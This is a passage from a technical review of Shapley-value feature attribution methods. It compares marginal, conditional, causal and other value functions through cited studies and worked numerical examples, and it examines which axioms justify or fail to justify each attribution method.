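The first used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal values gave BMI no credit. When the analysis included BMI as a fifth player, conditional values gave it a share and reduced the relative importance of the other features. The conditional credits therefore depended on which unused features the analyst listed as players. Chen and colleagues suggest that crediting an excluded feature could help reveal when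 a model depends on it through proxies, but concede that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

The second study concerned loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their means, in ranked order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. Following the marginal ranking reduced the log odds far more than following the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because replacing one feature with its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. The simulation also changed one feature at a time and held the rest fixed, whereas a real applicant who took a second job to raise their income might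 change several at once.

The third study aimed to learn about biology rather than about the model itself. Chen and colleagues started with real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by average absolute conditional value recovered more of the 40 true genes, at every point in the list, than ranking them by marginal value. Both rankings beat a random order. If Lasso keeps the wrong member of a correlated group, the true gene has a marginal value of zero but still gets a share of the credit under conditional values.

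Changing the model had a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, the marginal values spread credit over those features too and reflected the correlations better. An analyst who wants to learn about the data can therefore change either the value function or the training method.

Collecting more data does not make conditional and marginal Shapley values converge. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) simulated the model $f=2x_1+x_3$ with an unused feature $x_2$ whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.8. The study measured each feature's importance as its share of the reduction in squared error over the whole population. The exact importance of $x_2$ is 1.28 under the conditional value function and 0 under the marginal one. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each,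 the conditional confidence interval for $x_2$ excluded zero every time. The marginal interval excluded zero in only 5 percent of the datasets, which is the expected false-positive rate. Gnasso concludes that the two functions measure different quantities, and that the conditional one is relevant when the question is which features carry information about the prediction.

In practice, most users get marginal values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal function dominates recent research and that the most popular SHAP packages use it. The paper also notes that SHAP's creators came to favor this function because of its causal interpretation. It is a reasonable default for most questions about how a model works, but a poor one for finding which of several correlated genes to test in a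 laboratory.

### When one feature causes another

The intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe changes only the model's inputs, while a change in the world usually has further effects. Warm weather, for example, increases bicycle rentals. If a model predicts rentals from temperature alone, the season would receive no marginal credit, even though it affects the temperature.

Heskes and colleagues proposed the causal value function to include indirect effects, which marginal Shapley values leave out. They split each feature's credit into a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average output when the feature takes its actual value and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In the two-feature example with $x_2$ causing $x_1$, $x_1$'s credit of 0.6 is entirely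 direct and $x_2$'s credit of 0.4 is entirely indirect.

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both were about 13°C, which is cool for October but mild for December. The model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values gave both predictions nearly the same explanation, mostly temperature. Causal values divided the credit between season and temperature and gave the two days different explanations. They argue that the causal explanations are closer to how people explain events, citing psychological research, but they did not test the explanations on users.

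To use the method, the analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, but doesn't need a complete causal graph. For the rental data, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The analyst also has to state whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only in the second case. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates causal Shapley values from these two inputs.

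Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead use causal knowledge to change the weights. They keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes arrive before their effects, which gives up the symmetry axiom. Putting effects first moves credit from root causes to immediate ones. The table applies the usual causes-first rule to the example $f=x_1$.

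| Source of the correlation | Causal credits ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Asymmetric credits ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A third variable causes both | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Each affects the other | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Heskes and colleagues criticize the asymmetric result in the third row, where $x_2$ receives 0.4 although changing it would affect neither $x_1$ nor the output. They also show that asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength to the assumed graph. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. For an output of 1, both features receive 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, the credits become 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model are unchanged. However, they accept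 that asymmetric weights can be preferable when the causes have a clear order in time, since people often blame the event that started a chain.

Jung and colleagues introduced another variant, do-Shapley, in 2022. Its value function is $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, and it can explain the real outcome $Y$ as well as a model's prediction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) motivates it with an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. If education is the only present feature, the marginal function ignores the effect of education on seniority. The conditional function includes that effect but also uses education as evidence of the employee's age. The do-Shapley function follows the causal graph, in which education affects seniority but not age.

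The original method needed a separate formula for each coalition, and often separate trained models to evaluate it. Parafita and colleagues train one causal model of all the variables and use it to simulate every intervention. They also skip redundant coalitions. If A affects the outcome only through B, the coalition of both has the same value as B alone. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, skipping these coalitions reduced the time to explain one case from 26 minutes to 21. Parafita and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the full causal graph, and they warn that their approach is sensitive to errors in it.

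### Collider bias

Conditional values can also mislead someone who is interested only in the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The patient's blood glucose is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is noise. In this example, breakfast has no effect on diabetes, and 15 percent of patients have the disease.

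Suppose the glucose reading is 130. If carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 40, the probability of diabetes is about 88 percent. If it was 100, the probability is below 0.1 percent, because the breakfast explains the high reading. A model that predicts diabetes well from both features must therefore lower its prediction as intake rises. Conditional Shapley values then give a high intake negative credit, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

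Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes. Observing a collider creates an association between its causes even if they are otherwise independent. Statisticians call carbohydrate intake a suppressor. It has no association with diabetes on its own, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from the glucose reading.

Martin and Haufe propose a modified score, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley. It observes the feature under study but intervenes on the features that form its context. The contribution of feature $j$ to coalition $S$ becomes

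$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(X_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S)]$$

and the usual Shapley weights average these contributions. If someone sets the glucose value from outside, it no longer contains any information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate intake receives zero. Glucose keeps its positive credit, including the benefit of the correction for breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature with no path of association to the outcome in the causal graph always receives zero.

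Among the other causal methods, do-Shapley gives both features zero, since neither causes diabetes, while the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give a high carbohydrate intake negative credit. Martin and Haufe call this credit false. It is false as a statement about the disease, but it describes the model correctly, because the prediction falls when the recorded intake rises.

To test the idea more widely, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal systems with eight features each and measured how the estimated effect of one feature changed when they added a second feature to the context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the estimate far from the first feature's effect on its own, whereas intervening on it left the estimate almost unchanged. They used an algorithm to infer the causal graphs from the data, which was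 possible because the systems were linear and their noise was not normally distributed.

In a simulated diabetes dataset with BMI, glucose and average blood sugar, conditional Shapley values gave negative credit to a high BMI, although BMI on its own was positively associated with the disease. The cc-Shapley values gave it positive credit. On real protein measurements, cc-Shapley values were also closer than conditional values to each protein's individual association with the target, though that dataset has no independent record of the correct importances.

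Because cc-Shapley treats the feature under study differently from its context, its scores don't come from a single function $v(S)$ and generally don't add up to the output. The method also needs a causal graph, and two fitted models for every combination of feature and context, so in its present form it suits only small problems.

### Estimating conditional values

Estimating marginal values requires only a sample of background data. Estimating conditional values requires the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of present ones, and there is soon too little data to estimate all of these distributions.

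The simplest estimate of $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ averages the model's output over the training examples that match the input on every feature in $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi show what happens if each feature value of the input occurs only once in the data, as is common with continuous measurements. As soon as one feature is present, the only matching example is the input itself, so every nonempty coalition has the value $f(x)$. Whichever feature arrives first takes all the credit, and each of the $n$ features ends up with

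$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{n}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output over the data. In the two-feature example, both features would receive 0.5, whatever their correlation. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset is enough to produce this result.

One remedy is to count examples as matching if they are close to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on the diabetes data and got different credits, with no clear basis for choosing between them. Another is to assume a form for the joint distribution, such as a multivariate normal. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues instead train either a generative model to fill in absent features or a second model to predict the value of each coalition directly.

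Such estimates contain errors, and until recently they came without reliable error bars. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole population. With independent features and 500 cases, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those features contained it only 73 and 68 percent of the time, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Assuming the wrong form of dependence also made the intervals miss the true value more often. Conditional estimates are thus least reliable for strongly correlated features, where they also differ most from marginal estimates. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends giving the correlated features a single joint score or calculating the error bars with a different method.

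### Restricting the marginal sample

Another approach keeps the marginal function but excludes impossible inputs. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) does this with rules from the database behind a dataset. In its loan example, each applicant has an age and a life stage (young, middle or older), and age determines life stage. Standard SHAP can still combine an age of 35 with the life stage "older." For one rejected applicant, it ranked life stage as the most important feature, with a score of 0.23. With RelShap, which fills in "middle" whenever an age of 35 is present, life stage scored zero and age ranked first.

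Across the paper's test datasets, standard methods produced impossible combinations, which violate at least one rule, in 64 to 93 percent of coalitions on average, depending on the estimator and on which rules counted.

Lee and colleagues tested these methods on a model that depends only on age for valid inputs but adds a term based on life stage for impossible ones. Standard SHAP produced impossible inputs in 31.8 percent of coalitions, and it ranked life stage first more often as the extra term grew. An estimated conditional distribution produced them in 4.8 percent of coalitions, and ManifoldShap, which restricts samples to an estimated region of realistic data, did so in 5.1 percent. RelShap produced none and always ranked age first. The test's design favors RelShap, because the misleading term appears only for the impossible inputs that RelShap rules out, but the results do show that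 an estimated distribution can allow some impossible inputs.

The method depends on correct rules. Some come from the database design, but the software can also infer rules from the data, and those inferred from a small dataset may not hold in general. Even with a correct rule, the method can credit a feature the model ignores, which is the objection to conditional values. Suppose a model uses life stage and ignores age. Once age is present, the rule determines life stage and therefore the model's output, so age and life stage each receive half the credit.

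## What do the axioms settle, and what do they leave open?

In the last section, the marginal and conditional value functions gave different credits for the model $f=x_1$, yet both sets of credits satisfy Shapley's four axioms. The axioms determine how to divide a game's total value among its players, but not which game to choose. Citing them is therefore not enough to defend an attribution without also showing that they imply something useful about the model. The axioms were also originally conditions on fair payment, and whether explanations should meet them requires a separate argument.

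### Axioms for the game and axioms for the model

The null-player axiom applies to $v$, not to the model $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a dataset in which $(x,y)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$ equally often and, very rarely, $(5,5)$. The model is $f=y^2$, which ignores $x$. Its average output is about 2.5 and its output at $(5,5)$ is 25, leaving 22.5 to divide between $x$ and $y$.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
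|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $v(\{x\})$ | 25 | 2.5 |
| $v(\{y\})$ | 25 | 25 |
| $v(\{x,y\})$ | 25 | 25 |
| Credit for $x$ | 11.25 | 0 |
| Credit for $y$ | 11.25 | 22.5 |

In this data, $x=5$ occurs only with $y=5$, so in the conditional game $x$ alone raises the value to 25. The null-player axiom holds for $v$ but fails for $f$. Shapley's list includes this axiom to rule out methods such as equal division, which satisfies the other three axioms, yet the conditional game produces an equal division here.

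Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, but it arises because the players change between calculations. They add a second model, $f_2=x$, whose output at $(5,5)$ is 4 above its average. If $y$ is the only player for the first model and $x$ is the only player for the second, $y$ receives 22.5 and 0. For the combined model $y^2+x$, with both features as players, $y$ receives 13.25. With both features as players throughout, $y$ receives 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The same problem affects someone who computes conditional credits for each tree in a forest using only the features in that tree, because averaging those credits does not explain the whole forest. Marginal credits avoid the problem because leaving out an unused feature does not change the other features' credits.

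When a calculation is split into stages, the final credits can also violate axioms that hold at each stage. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. If it multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, $x_3$ receives half the credit and the others a quarter each. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ receives half. The credits satisfy symmetry within each layer but not for the network as a whole, and they differ between two networks that compute the same function. Applying the Shapley value to the whole function gives each input a third.

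Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies to each game once someone has defined it, but researchers build the game in many ways. A claim such as "features the model ignores get no credit" therefore needs its own proof for each value function. Because of this variety, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "inapplicable" to model explanation, which is a little too strong.

### Extra axioms for continuous features

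The mismatch disappears when absent features take their values from a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting credits Baseline Shapley. A feature that the model ignores is then always a null player. Two features that the model treats alike are symmetric players if they have the same actual value and the same baseline value. When models are added together, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the individual models.

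Even so, these properties do not single out Baseline Shapley. Its value function uses only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. A loan model also has outputs for all the incomes in between, and other methods can use them. The best known is integrated gradients, which appeared earlier in the neural-operator experiment:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

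The formula follows a straight line, so all the features move from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$ together. The method satisfies the same four axioms when they are restated for $f$, as do infinitely many other methods. Sundararajan and Najmi choose between methods with further axioms from the economics of cost sharing:

- Affine scale invariance. Changing a feature's units or zero point, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the credits unchanged. It should not matter whether a model takes temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
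- Demand monotonicity. If $f$ never decreases as a feature rises, then raising that feature's actual value must not lower its credit.
- Proportionality. If $f$ depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the credits are proportional to the feature values.

Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the four classical axioms plus affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is integrated gradients. The published statements of both results omit efficiency, but both need it, because doubling every credit would still satisfy the other axioms. The results build on Friedman and Moulin's theorems in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. The third method in that paper, serial cost sharing, satisfies demand monotonicity and a cap on the shares for goods of the same kind.

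Two functions show how far apart the methods can be. The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(5,1)$.

| Function | Total to share | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^3$ | 216 | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |

For the cube, $f(5,0)=125$ and $f(0,1)=1$, so Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ the average of 125 and $216-1$, which is 170. Integrated gradients divides the total in the ratio 5 to 1, as proportionality requires. For the minimum, $f$ is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline, so Baseline Shapley treats the features as equally necessary. Along the straight line, $x_2$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. (The preprint of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley here, but those figures do not follow from its definition.)

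The minimum also shows that integrated gradients fails demand monotonicity. At $(0.5,1)$ it credits $x_1$ with 0.5. Raising $x_1$ to 5 increases the output from 0.5 to 1 but reduces the credit for $x_1$ to zero. Under Baseline Shapley, the same change raises its credit from 0.25 to 0.5. Conditional credits can fail this axiom too. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $100x+y$ and the data contain $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. Changing the input from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lowers the credit for $y$ from about 16.1 to −7.9, although the output rises.

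Sundararajan and Najmi also show that the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients when each feature is split into more and more players, each responsible for an equal step from the baseline to the feature's actual value. With two steps per feature, the credits for the cube are 175 and 41, halfway between the two methods. As the steps get smaller, the credits approach 180 and 36. The two methods therefore disagree partly because they define the players differently.

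The published proof of these uniqueness results has a gap. It reduces model explanation to cost sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. But credits for a model's features can be negative, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the reduction is false as stated. The paper also shows what kinds of method the proof fails to rule out when credits can be negative. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,0)$. A method could add up changes along an indirect path from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$ and finally to $(1,0)$. It would satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom for $f$, but it would give $x_1$ a credit of 1 and $x_2$ a credit of −1, even though $x_2$ is the same in the baseline and the input, and the output is zero at both.

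Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. If moving any feature from its baseline toward its actual value never lowers $f$, no feature may receive negative credit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, efficiency, affine scale invariance and proportionality. For smooth models, it also shows that linearity, efficiency, the null-player axiom and non-decreasing positivity alone allow any weighted average over paths on which each feature moves only from its baseline toward its actual value. Integrated gradients uses one such path, and Baseline Shapley averages over $n!$ of them.

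Of the extra axioms, affine scale invariance is the easiest to defend for explanations, since the choice of units carries no information about the model. Proportionality is harder to justify. It suits investors who all contribute dollars and whose return depends only on the total, but a model rarely adds up features of the same kind, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs. They prefer integrated gradients for functions such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. When both features equal 2 and the baseline is zero, baseline Shapley splits the credit equally, which they call naive, while integrated gradients splits it 100 to 1 in favor of $x_1$. However, returning either feature to the baseline would reduce the output to zero, so an equal split is reasonable for someone who asks which features are necessary for a nonzero output.

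Demand monotonicity makes sense for a credit model in which a higher income always helps, because an applicant would be puzzled to see income's attribution fall after a raise. For image models, Sundararajan and Najmi point out a practical advantage of integrated gradients. With a black baseline, it evaluates darker versions of the image, whereas Baseline Shapley evaluates patchworks of black and original pixels. The axioms alone are not enough to choose between these considerations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, since no cost-sharing method satisfies every desirable property.

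### Giving up efficiency

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* explains how the classical axioms narrow the possible weights. A weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights fixed in advance, satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom. Adding symmetry forces the weights to depend only on coalition size, which gives the semivalues. Adding efficiency as well leaves only the Shapley value.

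Every semivalue has the form

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}p_{|S|}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad p_k=\int_0^1 t^k(1-t)^{n-1-k}\,d\mu(t)$$

The formula can be read as a random process in which every player other than $i$ joins independently with probability $t$, and then $i$ joins and changes the value. The probability $t$ is drawn from the distribution $\mu$. If $\mu$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the result is the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value, from John Banzhaf's 1965 work on voting power, fixes $t$ at one half, so every coalition has the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. Leave-one-out fixes $t$ at 1, so every other player is always present. Beta Shapley, which Kwon and Zou introduced for training data in 2022, draws $t$ with a density proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$. A large $\alpha$ puts more weight on small coalitions, and a large $\beta$ puts more on large ones.

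The earlier glove game, with one left-glove owner and two right-glove owners, shows the effect.

| Semivalue | Total weight on coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 others | Left-glove owner | Each right-glove owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67¢ | 17¢ | 100¢ |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 75¢ | 25¢ | 125¢ |
| Beta Shapley, $\alpha=4$, $\beta=1$ | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 33¢ | 13¢ | 60¢ |
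| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 100¢ | 0¢ | 100¢ |

All four methods give the left-glove owner the largest share, but the size of that lead varies, from 2.5 times each right-glove owner's share under Beta Shapley to the whole dollar under leave-one-out, which gives the right-glove owners nothing. The leave-one-out shares add up to a dollar only by coincidence.

Efficiency is nearly unavoidable for payments, because a firm with 100 dollars to distribute can't pay out 125. The effects reported for a prediction have no such limit. If an output requires two features, an analyst can truthfully report that removing either one would eliminate it, even though the two effects add up to double the output. The argument for efficiency in explanations is that it gives the numbers a scale. A credit of −3 in a loan score then means that the feature contributed −3 points to the difference between the applicant's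 score and the reference score, and the reader can check that the credits add up to the whole difference. Sundararajan and Najmi treat efficiency as part of what attribution means.

The scale matters less when people use the credits only to rank players. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, note that many researchers then regard efficiency as a redundant normalization, and that Beta Shapley and weighted versions of the Banzhaf value have often outperformed the Shapley value in practical tests. They also cite a result that interprets the weights without reference to payment. When the sum $b+\sum_{i\in S}x_i$ is fitted to $v(S)$ by weighted least squares, the fitted numbers $x_i$ rank the players exactly as a semivalue does, and the weights in the fit determine which semivalue it is. Choosing a semivalue for a ranking therefore means choosing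 which coalitions an additive summary should describe most accurately.

### Giving up symmetry

An attribution can satisfy the other three axioms while favoring some orders of arrival over others. In any single order, or any weighted average of orders, the marginal contributions add up to the total and a null player contributes nothing. The asymmetric Shapley values in the last section, which place causes before effects, are one example.

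Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry is redundant because another of their conditions, consistency, implies it. Consistency is a monotonicity condition: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its credit must be at least as large too. Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, which derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and this condition.

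Consistency does not guarantee that interchangeable features receive equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample with a model that multiplies three independent features, each of which is almost always 0 but equals 1 in the case to explain. If the features are always added in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, the last one receives nearly all the credit, although the three are interchangeable. This method still satisfies consistency because each feature's credit is one of its marginal contributions.

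van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis, supplies the missing proofs of Lundberg and Lee's two main theorems and locates the error. One step of their argument swaps two players, which is legitimate only if symmetry already holds. The thesis has a counterexample with just two players. Each is worth 1 alone and they are worth 3 together. A fixed order gives one of them 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

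van Batenburg restores symmetry to the list of conditions and limits both symmetry and consistency to features that are present in the case being explained. The thesis also corrects the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which can give credits that fail to add up when some features are missing from the case. In one example they sum to 1 when they should sum to 2. SHAP users don't need to recalculate anything because of the mistake about symmetry, since the standard Shapley formula weights all orders equally anyway. But the mistake has persisted in the literature. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) still states that efficiency, monotonicity and the null-player condition are enough to determine the Shapley value.

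Symmetry does not follow from the other conditions, so it needs its own defense. In a payment problem, it is unfair to pay one of two workers more when their contributions are identical. Features cannot be treated unfairly, so explanations need a different argument, based on information. If two features play the same role in $v$, unequal credits reflect something that $v$ does not contain, and a reader might mistake it for a fact about the model. *Asymmetric Shapley values* accepts that the axioms give useful control but argues that they are often too restrictive for explaining models, because an analyst may know which feature causes the other. This is a good reason to drop symmetry if the analyst reports the assumed order. Without a reason to prefer one order, weighting all orders equally is the safer default.

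### Giving up linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity by arguing that attribution forces a model into a linear summary, so it should preserve any linear structure the model already has. Linearity is also convenient because it lets an analyst average credits over the trees in a forest or over reference inputs.

Linearity in $v$ does not guarantee linearity in $f$, which is sometimes impossible. *Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) divides the risk of a financial model, measured for example by the standard deviation, among the model's inputs. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have standard deviations of 3 and 4. For a portfolio of either asset alone, efficiency and the null-player axiom assign all the risk to that asset. If credits were linear in $f$, the assets would therefore get credits of 3 and 4 in the combined portfolio. These add up to 7, but the portfolio's standard deviation is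 5. The Shapley value avoids this contradiction because it is linear only in $v$, and it gives credits of 2 and 3. Euler's decomposition, a nonlinear rule from finance, gives 1.8 and 3.2, which also add up to 5. Chen considers both rules fair and sees the main benefit of linearity in $v$ as a more transparent formula for complex models.

The least core is a well-known alternative that gives up linearity. It keeps efficiency and chooses credits that minimize the largest shortfall $e$ of any coalition:

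$$\min_{x,e}\ e\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}x_i+e\ \ge\ v(S)-v(\varnothing)\ \text{ for every } S,\qquad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

When several solutions exist, the egalitarian least core takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-player game from the start of the report, where $v(A)=4$, $v(B)=2$ and $v(AB)=10$, any division that gives A at least 4 and B at least 2 leaves no shortfall. The rule selects 5 for A and 5 for B, while the Shapley values are 6 and 4. Applying the rule separately to the game's three parts (4 units from A, 2 from B and 4 that require both) and adding the results also gives 6 and 4, so the rule is not linear.

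The egalitarian least core violates consistency. If $v(B)$ rises to 6 and $v(AB)$ to 14, A's marginal contributions are still 4 and 8, but its credit rises from 5 to 7. The Shapley value leaves A's credit at 6 and gives B the whole increase. Young's theorem derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and consistency without assuming linearity, so any other method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must violate consistency.

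The least core also needs a new justification when the players are features. Economists value it because a group that receives less than it could earn alone has a reason to leave, but features such as pixels or income figures can't leave. Li and colleagues instead interpret the least core as fitting an additive summary to the game by limiting the summary's worst error.

Li and colleagues object to linearity because very different games can share the same Shapley values. For example, suppose three players are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the value of every coalition is the sum of its members' values. The Shapley values are then 3, 2 and 1. If the value of player 2 alone rises from 2 to 6 and the value of players 1 and 3 together rises from 4 to 8, the Shapley values do not change, because they depend only on the differences in value between complementary coalitions.

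The best order for adding the players differs between the two games. Li and colleagues score an order by adding up $v$ after each player joins, a measure called inclusion AUC. Adding the players by Shapley value, highest first, scores $3+5+6=14$ in both games. That is the best possible score in the first game, but in the second, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 both score 17. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that with three or more players, the possible orders can be divided into at least two groups. For any game and any one of these groups, the game can be changed so that all the best orders fall in that group while every Shapley value stays the same.

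They also found two four-player games for which ranking by Shapley value gives the best possible order, but when they added the games together, it gave the worst possible order.

The theorem gives good reason not to use Shapley values to select players, but it is a weaker argument against linearity. Every continuous rule that reduces $2^n$ coalition values to $n$ credits, linear or not, loses information because it gives some different games the same credits. The case for a nonlinear method therefore depends on whether it keeps more of the information that a particular task needs.

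The new methods that Li and colleagues propose choose $b$ and $x$ to minimize

$$\Big(\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Big|\,b+\sum_{i\in S}x_i-v(S)\Big|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$, this is the Banzhaf value. For more than two players, any other $p$ above 1 gives a nonlinear method that still treats interchangeable players equally and assigns null players zero. A larger $p$ puts more weight on the coalitions that the additive summary fits worst, and as $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest error counts.

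Li and colleagues trained a small tree-based model on each of 12 datasets and ranked the features for 100 inputs per model. They compared six nonlinear methods (five of the new ones and the egalitarian least core) with eleven linear ones (the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley settings, one of which is the ordinary Shapley value). A nonlinear method had the highest average inclusion AUC on 10 of the 12 datasets, and on two of those, it was the least core. Choosing the best method separately for each dataset makes the nonlinear group look stronger than any one of its members, but the version with $p=5$ alone beat every linear method on 8 datasets. Some gains were large, such as 27.3 against 24.5 on one dataset, while others were negligible.

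These results favor nonlinear methods for finding a set of features that raises the model's output quickly. They do not show whether the size of each credit is informative. All the methods used the same value function, which filled in absent features from statistics stored in the trees, so the results show better rankings only for that value function.

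## Does a high or low score show that the model uses a feature?

People usually read attributions to learn how a model behaves. A 2021 study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes the study as an example of how people use these scores. Readers also commonly infer that changing a feature with a large score would change the output, and that the top-ranked features are enough to determine the prediction. All three inferences are sound for some games but not in general.

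### Three inferences and one small tree

All three fail for a regression tree that Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) describe in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. The tree has two yes-or-no features. Its output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the output is −0.5 if $x_2=0$ and 1.5 if $x_2=1$. All four inputs are equally likely, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree. For the input $(1,1)$, the values are

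$$v(\varnothing)=0.75,\quad v(\{x_1\})=1,\quad v(\{x_2\})=1.25,\quad v(\{x_1,x_2\})=1$$

Feature $x_1$ contributes 0.25 when added first and −0.25 when added second, so its average contribution, which is its score, is 0. Feature $x_2$ contributes 0.5 when added first and 0 when added second, so its score is 0.25.

The feature $x_1$ matters even though its score is zero, since $x_1=1$ fixes the output at 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. The score is zero because the two contributions of $x_1$ cancel. Contributions can't cancel in a game where no player ever lowers a coalition's value, so a score of zero there means that every contribution is zero. In one such game, the value of $S$ is the share of the output's variance that the best prediction from the features in $S$ can explain. An extra feature never makes the best prediction worse, so no contribution is negative. Games that explain a single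 prediction rarely rule out negative contributions.

The larger score is also misleading, because feature $x_2$ gets all the credit even though changing it has no effect while $x_1=1$. With a single baseline and a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score equals the change in output from returning it to its baseline value. In other models, a nonzero marginal score shows only that the output depends on the feature for some inputs, perhaps far from the one being explained. A nonzero conditional score doesn't show even that, because a feature the model doesn't use can get credit through its correlation with one it does use.

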